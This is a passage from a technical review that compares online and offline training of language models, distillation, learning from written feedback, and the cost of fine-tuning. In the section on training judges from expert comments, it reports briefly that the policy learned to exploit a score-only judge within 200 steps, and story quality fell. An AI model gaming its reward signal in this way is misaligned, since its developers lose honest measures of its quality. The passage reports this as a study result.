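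A third possibility was that offline policies are poor at judging which of two answers is better. A policy can be used to judge by picking the answer that has gained more probability since training began. The preference models agreed with the golden model on 70 to 90% of their training pairs, while offline policies of the same size reached about 70% at most. This fits Swamy and colleagues' view that judging is easier to learn than writing. But offline policies that judged more accurately did not write better answers, and the online policies, which wrote the best answers, judged the stored pairs no better than chance.

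Next, to test whether losses that compare two answers caused the gap, the team replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better answer of each pair. The gap remained except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so variety may explain more of the gap here. Finally, they trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed slowly with size but did not close.

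The models belong to the older T5 family, and the team tested them on prompts from the training data, so the size of the gap may differ for current models on new prompts. A more serious limitation for small budgets is that the comparison matched KL divergence but not the amount of computation. A standard online run of 4,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step, required the policy to generate 256,000 answers, while an offline run required none. The study shows that online training can produce a better model from the same labels, but it did not test which method produces a better model for the same money.

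### DPO against PPO in 2024

Two other studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) also tested *iterative* DPO, in which the model writes new answers after each round of training and a reward model or a program labels them for the next round. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for dialogue and safety and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama for programming.

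| Test | Instruction tuning only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (reward-model score) | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competitive programming problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

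When GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers directly, it rated PPO's better in 42% of cases and DPO's better in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was much larger in competitive programming, where the DPO model wrote meaningless snippets and scored zero. That score looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair measure of the method.

PPO can also fail to improve a model. With a small batch size and none of the team's refinements, it cut the score on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, rescaled rewards and a reference model that slowly followed the policy raised the score to 44.4%. Even then, PPO did not help the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which solved 30.0% before PPO and 29.4% after.

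Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller gap on a wider range of tests. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with DPO and with PPO, using the same labeled pairs from five preference datasets, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher overall. It was better by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but worse by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and several datasets left the model below its starting score of 56.8.

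PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. More than 95% of PPO's time went into generating answers. The team cut a run from 60 hours to 12 by having the policy generate answers for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, which meant that it learned from some slightly outdated answers. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0 on that dataset. However, the slower setup scored 62.2 in the main comparison, so differences of half a point may be mostly chance.

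### Refreshing the answers occasionally

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the model that writes the answers. In their *semi-online* training, a copy of the policy writes the answers and receives the policy's current weights every $s$ training steps. Training is fully online when $s$ is 1. In the offline runs, the copy never changed, so those answers also came from the model itself, as it was before training.

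They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and for chat, a downloaded reward model scored them. They also tried GRPO, an online algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A(y_i) = r(y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(y_j)$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely.

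The results below include Arena-Hard, which, like AlpacaEval 2, uses a model to judge answers. GPT-4o was the judge for both.

| Training | Steps between updates | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
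| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step. For chat, updating every 100 steps made training unstable, but updating every 10 steps closed over 90% of the gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard it closed only about 40% of the gap, or 97% with an older GPT-4 as the judge. Online DPO did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that the source of the answers mattered more than the algorithm.

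Semi-online training needs as many answers as online training, but the model can generate them in large batches, which is faster. Someone with a single machine could alternate between generating answers and training on them. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 high-end GPUs for most runs, so they did not test such a setup.

Online DPO on chat prompts alone improved the chat scores but reduced the model's MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together produced scores of 57.3 on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

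### On-policy distillation with the computing counted

Thinking Machines tested whether on-policy distillation takes less compute than training on more of a teacher's answers. The company first trained the base model Qwen3-8B on answers to 400,000 prompts from the OpenThoughts data, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared how many arithmetic operations each method needed to reach 70%.

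| Method | Student's computing | Teacher's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 1.6 million more prompts | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| On-policy distillation | 8.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 8.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

On-policy distillation took 150 steps and about 77,000 prompts, with four answers to each. It used about one-ninth as much computing as offline training on the teacher's answers if those answers can be downloaded for free, and about one-thirtieth if someone has to generate them. Both methods first require training the student on 400,000 prompts, and including that step reduces the savings to a factor of 3.4 or 4.4, respectively. The computing figure for offline training is an extrapolation, because Thinking Machines did not train on the prompts beyond the first 400,000.

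The company also cites figures from the Qwen team, which started from a similar model at 55.0%. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. Neither figure includes the computing used to make the teacher. The same applies to another experiment, in which Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model in fewer than ten. The distillation took 50 to 100 times less computing than the reinforcement learning, but only because the reinforcement learning had already produced the model to copy.

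A third experiment may be more useful to small builders. Thinking Machines trained the chat version of Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with general chat data. This raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original chat model as the teacher, then brought IFEval back up to 83% and raised the company score to 41%. The distillation required no stronger model, reward model or preference labels.

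Offline training on a model's own answers did not preserve its abilities as well as online training did. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the model had just written, the model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. This is probably because, after the first few updates, the stored answers no longer match what the model would write.

Thinking Machines ran the experiments on Tinker, its own training service, so it has an interest in the method's success. *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL* (Eric Tang, 2025) provides an open implementation with scripts, so others can try the method without Tinker.

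On-policy distillation can fail even when the teacher scores highly. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the student and teacher must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities that the student has not already encountered in training.

### Several teachers for one student

Ma and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare the multi-teacher version, which Xiaomi and other developers now use to merge specialist models, with its offline counterpart. They trained one specialist each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then combined the three into a single student. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting model and each specialist the student closed.

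| Field | Offline, on the specialists' answers | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 101% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 81% | 91% |
| Software engineering | 65% | 95% |

Offline training was slightly better at instruction following and much worse at software engineering, where a task can involve a long series of commands. One would expect this if errors build up over long answers, although a single benchmark is weak evidence. Reinforcement learning on all three fields at once covered 88% of the distance on average, and on-policy distillation covered 94%. Reinforcement learning also needed 150,000 to 180,000 samples per field, while on-policy distillation leveled off after 25,000 to 30,000 in two of the fields. These counts exclude the training of the specialists.

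In MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, the combined model matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.2 points on the others. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says Xiaomi by default adds other rewards to the teachers' grades, such as whether the final answer is right. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a run that used only the teachers' grades. Solar Open 2's developers had to run all the teachers alongside a 250-billion-parameter student. A small builder with one downloaded teacher does not have this problem.

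### Using a small sampling budget

None of the preference studies compared methods at equal cost, so it is unclear whether a few hundred dollars would help more if spent on sampling or on better data. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest choosing the data first, since a good dataset made far more difference than PPO did and is often free to download.

If there is money left for, say, 20,000 answers, the builder's own model should write them, preferably in batches. The starting model could write 4,000, a reward model or a program could label them, and after a round of DPO the updated model could write the next 4,000. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, ordinary DPO produced safe answers 71.8% of the time, and two rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 99.7%, though the answers became less helpful. Five rounds would still update the writing model much less often than Lanchantin and colleagues'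 chat runs, which updated it after roughly 300 prompts, so the gain could well be smaller.

For mathematics and other reasoning, on-policy distillation probably makes better use of the same answers if a stronger open model from the student's own family is available. The student should first train on stored answers from a teacher, as it did in the Thinking Machines experiment. A small PPO run is the riskiest choice because PPO did so badly with small batches. With any method, the builder should test the model after each round on something the reward model does not score, such as mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat model lost 12 points there while its chat scores rose.

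## Experiments on learning from feedback in words

The preference methods compared so far reduce a judge's opinion to a ranking, a score or a pass-or-fail mark. A judge who can rank two answers can usually also explain what is wrong with them, and researchers have tried several ways of training a model on such explanations.

### What a comment carries that a score does not

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes the function, and the user replies, "Don't include n." A low score would count equally against every token of the answer, but this comment points to the "+ 1" that makes the function include n.

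Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, compare two comments, one calling an answer redundant but correct and the other calling an answer compact but full of typos. A judge might convert both comments to a score of 0.8, although the answers need different corrections. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because it is easier to earn praise for a simple sum than for a difficult program.

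Written feedback helps most when every attempt fails. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if all eight of its answers score zero, but the eight error messages may still contain enough information to fix the program.

Feedback in words is difficult to train on because no algorithm can maximize a sentence. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey, arranges training methods by how much of the judge's wording they keep. Preference methods such as DPO keep the least, and methods that put the whole comment into the model's prompt keep the most. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to be so receptive to comments may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

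### Imitating a revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used comments to produce better answers and then trained on those. They call this *imitation learning from language feedback*, or ILF. Their task was to summarize Reddit posts, and the procedure had four steps:

1. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarizes a post.
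2. A paid annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming in words.
3. The same model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revisions. It then judges which revision best incorporates the comment.
4. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

The comment is gone by the last step, which is ordinary instruction tuning. Scheurer and colleagues derive it from a more ambitious goal. For a post $c$, they want the model to match a distribution that favors good summaries $x$:

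$$p^*(x|c) \propto e^{\beta R(x|c)}$$

where $R$ measures quality. Instruction tuning of the model $\pi$ on summaries from $p^*$ would achieve this, since it minimizes the forward KL divergence. Nobody can sample from $p^*$, so they sample revisions instead and weight each one by $p^*/q$, where $q$ is the probability that the revision procedure produces it. They can't compute $q$ either, so they assume that it is the same for every revision. As $\beta$ grows without limit, all the weight falls on the best revision $x^*$, and only the loss $-\ln \pi(x^*|c)$ remains. The assumption about $q$ is convenient rather than realistic, so the experiments have to justify the method.

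With up to 5,000 posts, training on revisions worked at least as well as training on summaries the annotators had written. The annotators had also compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model on these comparisons. When the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries by the ILF model, evaluators preferred the result to a human summary 50.8% of the time. Combining the two kinds of feedback worked better than using either alone.

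The model was weak at judging its own revisions. In a human evaluation, its choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, while the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time.

Revising also required a large model. In a test where the comment named up to three offensive words to remove from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence in 38.5% of cases. The 6.7-billion-parameter version did so in 8.2% and the smallest ones in under 2%. Small models have improved greatly since then, but a builder should still check that the model can use comments before paying for thousands of them. The dataset and the human evaluations cost Scheurer and colleagues $40,000.

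### Training on good and bad answers with labels

ILF discards the original answer once the model has revised it. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) keeps the bad answers and labels them. A training text might contain a request to explain neural networks to a six-year-old, then "Bad:" and a poor answer, then "Good:" and an excellent one. The loss covers the answers but not the labels. After training, users end the prompt with "Good:" and the model continues with the kind of answer that followed this label in training.

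The two answers in a preference pair are often very similar, so a model could learn to write the good answer by copying most of the bad one. To discourage this, the team randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. They also mixed in some ordinary text, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

The researchers trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and models from Meta's OPT family on three public sets of human preferences. Seventy-five people compared the models' answers. For summaries, they preferred Chain of Hindsight in 45.3% of cases and a PPO-trained model in 30.8%, with the rest tied. For dialogue, the figures were 36.9% and 23.4%. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on small models but better on larger ones.

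We can learn little about comments from these results, because a program generated the feedback from ratings, using templates such as "A good summary" and "a worse summary". When the team trained a model with only good-or-bad labels in place of the templates, evaluators found no difference between the two models' summaries in 74.3% of cases. They preferred the template model's summaries in 15.1% and the label model's in 10.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on bad answers as well as good ones.

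*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces *hindsight instruction relabeling*, which changes the instruction to fit the model's answer and trains on the new pair. Suppose the model has to count the fruits in a list of six fruits and three musical instruments, and it wrongly answers five. The method rewrites the instruction to ask for a wrong count, which makes five a correct response. An extra loss term makes each answer more likely under its own instruction than under the others in the batch, so that the model can't ignore the instruction.

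The method alternates between sampling new answers and training on the relabeled ones, so it is not purely offline. On 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-Large, it beat PPO by 11.2% and imitating only the correct answers by 32.6%. Here too, the feedback came from a script that checked whether each answer was right.

*ALT*, the method of *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), replaces such labels with feedback in words. The model writes answers, a feedback provider comments on each, and the model then trains to produce each answer from the prompt and the comment. Afterward, the user can get a good answer by adding the kind of comment a good answer would receive to the prompt. The process can repeat with new answers, so that the model learns more precisely what the comment means.

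### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form and compared it directly with training on scores. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the probability that the starting model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p(c|x,y)$ the probability that a judge who reads this answer writes comment $c$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an answer once the comment is known:

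$$P(y|x,c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,p(c|x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,p(c|x,y')}$$

Suppose the model writes answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the judge would call them "correct and clear" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05. The products are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 0.15. Dividing each product by 0.15 gives the probabilities of the three answers given that comment, which are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. The probability of A, the best answer, has risen from 0.1 to 0.53 without anyone assigning it a score.

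For a positive comment $c^+$, this distribution is also the optimum of the objective behind DPO, with $\ln p(c^+|x,y)$ as the reward and $\beta$ set to 1. It is not directly usable, however, because the judge comments only on finished answers and cannot guide the model token by token. Maximizing that reward is impractical too, because a judge supplies comments and not the probability of every comment it might have written. Luo and colleagues therefore minimize the forward KL divergence, which requires only samples:

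$$\max_\theta\; E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\,E_{c\sim p(\cdot|x,y)}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y|x,c)\big]$$

This is instruction tuning with the comment placed in front of the instruction. The trained model is the *feedback-conditional policy*, or FCP.

In the offline stage, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model generated eight answers to each question. The team dropped questions on which all eight were right or all were wrong, then kept one right and one wrong answer to each remaining question. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on both, and FCP trained on all the comments, positive and negative. Luo and colleagues needed answer keys to choose the data in this experiment, although they describe the method as working without verifiers or data filtering. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to pick the positive comments for the next stage.

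The online stage repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a positive comment $c^+$ from the pool for each prompt.
2. The current policy writes four answers with that comment in its prompt.
3. GPT-5-nano writes a new comment $c$ on each answer.
4. The policy trains to produce the answer from $c$, not from $c^+$.

In symbols, round $t$ maximizes

$$E_{c^+}\,E_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot|x,c^+)}\,E_{c\sim p(\cdot|x,y)}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y|x,c)\big]$$

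with the answers coming from the previous version of the policy, $\pi_{\theta_t}$. If the policy aims for "correct and clear" and the judge calls the result incoherent, the policy learns to associate that answer with incoherence. An answer that earns the praise it aimed for becomes more likely the next time.

The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
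| None (base model) | 27.0% |
| Offline, on correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Offline FCP | 28.8% |
| GRPO from the base model | 38.4% |
| Offline on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% |
| Offline FCP, then the online stage | 38.7% |

In offline training, the comments helped less than a simple filter for correctness. Almost all of FCP's gain came from the online stage, as one would expect from the experiments on preference pairs. Its final lead of 0.3 points over GRPO is too small to matter, and it depends on the settings. FCP reached 38.7% with 2,048 prompts per round and four updates, but only 35.3% with 512 prompts and one update. GRPO also learned from GPT-5-nano's scores, and it might have done better with a program that checked the answers. On three tests of general reasoning, FCP averaged 47.8%, against 47.5% for the best combination with GRPO.

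The model learned to match its answers to the comment in the prompt, so training on bad answers did not stop it from writing good ones. After the offline stage, it solved 68.5% of MATH500 when the prompt contained a fully positive comment and 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of its answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under the positive comment.

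This responsiveness caused trouble when the positive comments praised brevity. The policy produced a concise answer, the judge labeled it concise, and training then favored even shorter ones, so answers kept shrinking and the loss became unstable. After the team removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer, which usually helps in mathematics. Builders who use this method should look for other qualities that answers can have too much of, such as politeness.

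Luo and colleagues also tested cruder comments in the style of ordinary users, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". With these, the average fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still 5.8 points above the base model. But GPT-5-nano wrote these comments too, in the same response as its careful reviews. Real users are often mistaken or talking about something else, so their comments would probably lower the average by more than 2.5 points.

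The direction of prediction mattered. *Critique fine-tuning* trains a model to write the comment from the answer instead of the answer from the comment. With the same brief comments, it reduced the average to 9.1%.

### The model as its own teacher

Hübotter and colleagues' method, *self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO), is a form of on-policy distillation without a second model. The student generates an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in its answer with the feedback in the prompt. Training moves the student toward these new probabilities with the usual on-policy distillation loss, in which $\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,f,y_{<t})$ replaces the separate teacher. The program holds this distribution fixed during each update, since the teacher might otherwise learn to ignore the feedback.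 In the Python example, suppose the student gave the token that starts "+ 1" a probability of 0.9, and gives it 0.1 when "Don't include n." is in the prompt. That token receives an advantage of $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, about −2.2, while tokens that the comment does not affect have advantages near zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage. As in other on-policy distillation, the teacher generates no text, so SDPO takes little more compute per step than GRPO.

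Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution if another of the model's attempts had succeeded. SDPO raised the share of solved problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2% and needed four times as many answers as SDPO to reach that score. The model was trained and tested on the same problems, with a random half of the tests visible during training. The scores therefore allow a comparison of the two methods but are weak evidence of the model's skill on new problems.

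The two parts of the feedback worked better together than alone. After 60 steps, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt reduced this to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stick to the original approach.

The team also ran an offline-style comparison that closely resembles ILF. They had the model write new answers with the feedback in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on the successful ones. This reached 42.7%, about six points lower than when the model used the same feedback to grade its own tokens. It also required twice as many answers per step and did more damage to the model's other abilities.

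SDPO can be run on a modest budget. In one set of experiments on science questions and tool use, each run took about six hours on four GPUs. The environment indicated only whether an answer was right, so SDPO used successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long.

However, SDPO needs a student that can make use of feedback. Its lead over GRPO was smaller for smaller models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it copied the student's latest weights, training eventually failed.

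### Learning from a second attempt

Error messages are free, but most feedback on writing or reasoning has to come from a person or another model, and it is not available once the assistant is in use. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore aimed to improve the model's first answer. In training, the model answers, receives a comment and tries again. Rewarding both attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to use comments better, but on most tasks its first answers were about as good as after normal GRPO.

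Their *self-distillation* method trains the model to give the second answer straight away, without seeing the comment. Each second answer receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If two of eight first answers are right and, thanks to the comments, all eight second answers are, each second answer has an advantage of 0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the second answers instead would make every advantage zero, and the model would learn nothing from its corrections.

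Their other method, *feedback modeling*, adds a loss for predicting the comment. This resembles the critique fine-tuning that failed for Luo and colleagues, but here the added loss only supplements reinforcement learning. Predicting comments lets the model learn from wrong answers, and afterward the model can criticize and revise its own work.

The student model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the comments. The table gives scores for first answers. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, and LitBench is a creative-writing test in which a model grades the answers from 1 to 10.

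| Test | Before | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were very large on puzzles that resembled the training questions and small in mathematics, where the test questions differed more from the training set. To test whether the wording mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, and self-distillation did clearly worse.

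That control shows that the content of the comments helped, but not that comments are a better form of feedback than scores. The commenting model was about 30 times the size of the student, and its comments could convey knowledge that the student lacked, which a reward of 0 or 1 cannot do. Some of the lead over GRPO is probably distillation from a stronger model. Comparing these methods with on-policy distillation from the same Qwen model would help settle the question, but that comparison is harder because Qwen and Llama split text into different tokens.

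### Training the teacher as well

SDPO never trains the model to interpret feedback. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue that the teacher's guidance therefore stops being useful as the student improves. Their method, VPD, alternates between training the teacher and training the student, which are the same network with and without the feedback $C$ in the prompt.

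The teacher's turn uses a relative of DPO. For each answer, the program computes how much the feedback changes its probability:

$$\tilde r = \beta\ln\frac{q(y|x,C)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. DPO would compare a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, but here every answer has its own feedback, so no two prompts match. VPD instead treats each answer separately and minimizes

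$$-\ln\sigma(\tilde r^{+}-\delta)-\ln\sigma\big(-(\tilde r^{-}-\delta)\big)$$

where $\tilde r^{+}$ belongs to a right answer, $\tilde r^{-}$ to a wrong one, and $\delta$ is a running average of the two. The teacher learns to find right answers more likely after reading the feedback, and wrong answers less likely. Then the student takes about five SDPO-style steps toward the improved teacher. The extra work lengthens training by 30 to 55%.

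Li and colleagues repeated the LiveCodeBench experiment with the same model and a similar setup.

| Training | Original experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 28.1% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 45.6% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 47.3% |
| VPD | not tested | 49.6% |

SDPO's lead over GRPO fell from 7.6 points to 1.7, mainly because GRPO did better in the repeat. VPD's lead over SDPO is about three problems out of 131. The evidence for VPD is stronger on science questions, where it averaged 77.2% over four subjects with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, against 74.4% for SDPO and 73.1% for GRPO. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version, SDPO scored 3.5 points below GRPO, but VPD scored 4.5 points above it. The larger version reached 78.1% when it wrote the comments on its own failed answers, so a stronger commenter is not always necessary.

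Li and colleagues also report where their method fails. In mathematics, SDPO's training collapsed and VPD only delayed the collapse, while GRPO reached 83.8% on MATH500. SDPO and VPD also broke down when they started from a base model, which may not interpret the feedback well enough to act as a teacher. FCP succeeded in mathematics from a base model, but a separate model wrote the comments, so the problem may be self-teaching rather than feedback in words. For a small builder, these results suggest doing instruction tuning first and keeping GRPO for mathematics.

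### Using an expert's comments to train a judge

None of these methods addresses the cost of the comments. FCP's online stage requires a new comment for every answer, over 8,000 per round. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses an expert's comments to improve a cheap judge, which then scores the answers for GRPO. Before or soon after the policy starts to exploit the judge's weaknesses, training pauses. The expert writes comments on a sample of the policy's latest answers, the judge learns from them, and training resumes.

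They tested this on two tasks that have no answer key. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. In each case, the cheap judge was based on the same model as the policy. Training directly on the expert's scores took around 100,000 graded answers and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each cheaper method achieved, and how many times fewer expert judgments it needed.

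| What the cheap judge learned from | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading prompt only | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on comments | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer comments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more comments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Adding a rubric to the judge's prompt helped with stories, but updating it after the first round added little. For plans, the rubric did no better than the original grading prompt. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better. For stories, the cheapest version began with 3,000 comments, added 1,500 at each update and still gained about 31 of the 39 points. Choosing the answers on which the judge was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, produced no better rubrics than choosing them at random.

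Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many graded answers as in their largest fine-tuning run. After every update, the policy learned to exploit this judge within 200 steps, and the quality of its stories fell. A judge trained on the full comments remained useful for 800 steps. In another run, training on the comments without the scores did no harm. The comments may not explain the whole difference, though, because the score-only judge returned a number immediately, while the others first wrote out their reasoning.

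They ran each method only once or twice, and the expert was a language model. In the experiments on FCP and second attempts, GPT-5-nano and the large Qwen model also gave the feedback in place of a human. A human expert might be harder to learn from than a model, which comments at length, in a consistent style and on every answer it receives. Human comments are also far more expensive. Scheurer and colleagues spent about $8 per training post, including the comparisons, reference summaries and final evaluations. At that rate, even the 3,000 comments that start Ye and Benton's cheapest version would cost about $24,000, so a builder with a few thousand dollars would have to get most of them from a model.

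## The cost of tuning a released base model

Paying people to comment on answers can use up a small budget before training begins. The training is cheap, and anyone can estimate its price from the size of the model and the dataset.

### The arithmetic of an offline run

A language model spends most of its computing on multiplying numbers by its weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts the steps for one weight matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Computing the output for one token takes $N^2$ multiplications, each followed by an addition. Working backward from the error takes another $N^2$ to pass the error on to earlier layers, and $N^2$ more to find out how each weight should change. That makes three multiply-adds, or six operations, per weight and token. For a model with $P$ parameters that trains on $T$ tokens, the total is

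$$C \approx 6PT$$

Suppose a base model has 3 billion parameters and the dataset has 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Training for three passes over the data means processing 75 million tokens, which takes $1.35 \times 10^{18}$ operations. An H100, the Nvidia GPU that most of these projects rent, can do at most about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable figure for training, the run takes 57 minutes.

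In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. The run therefore costs about $3.

The teacher's answers usually cost more. The table counts all 25 million tokens in the examples as teacher output, which slightly overstates the cost. The prices for the two paid models date from June 2026. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists a DeepSeek model at $3.48 per million output tokens, and *AI Benchmark Report* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at $50. The figures for Llama use the cost per example that Magpie's developers reported for generating data on rented GPUs.

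| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training the 3-billion-parameter student | $2.60 |
| Answers from Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | $6 |
| Answers from Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | $55 |
| Answers from the DeepSeek model | $87 |
| Answers from Claude Fable 5 | $1,250 |

At DeepSeek's price, training would cost as much as the teacher's answers only once the student reached about 100 billion parameters. A builder who wants to save money would therefore do better to look for a cheaper teacher or a free dataset, and can afford to train several times.

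Reasoning data raises the cost of both training and generating answers. The examples in one OpenThoughts experiment averaged 11,600 tokens. Training on 50,000 examples of that length would take 22 hours and cost about $60, and generating the answers with DeepSeek would cost about $2,000. The real training cost would be somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows quickly as texts get longer.

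### The same sum for an online run

In an online run, the student generates the answers. If it generates eight answers of 500 tokens to each of 50,000 prompts, the run produces 400,000 rollouts and 200 million tokens. For each token, generation takes two operations per parameter, training takes six, and running a reference model for the KL penalty takes another two. The total is $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about four times as many as in the offline run.

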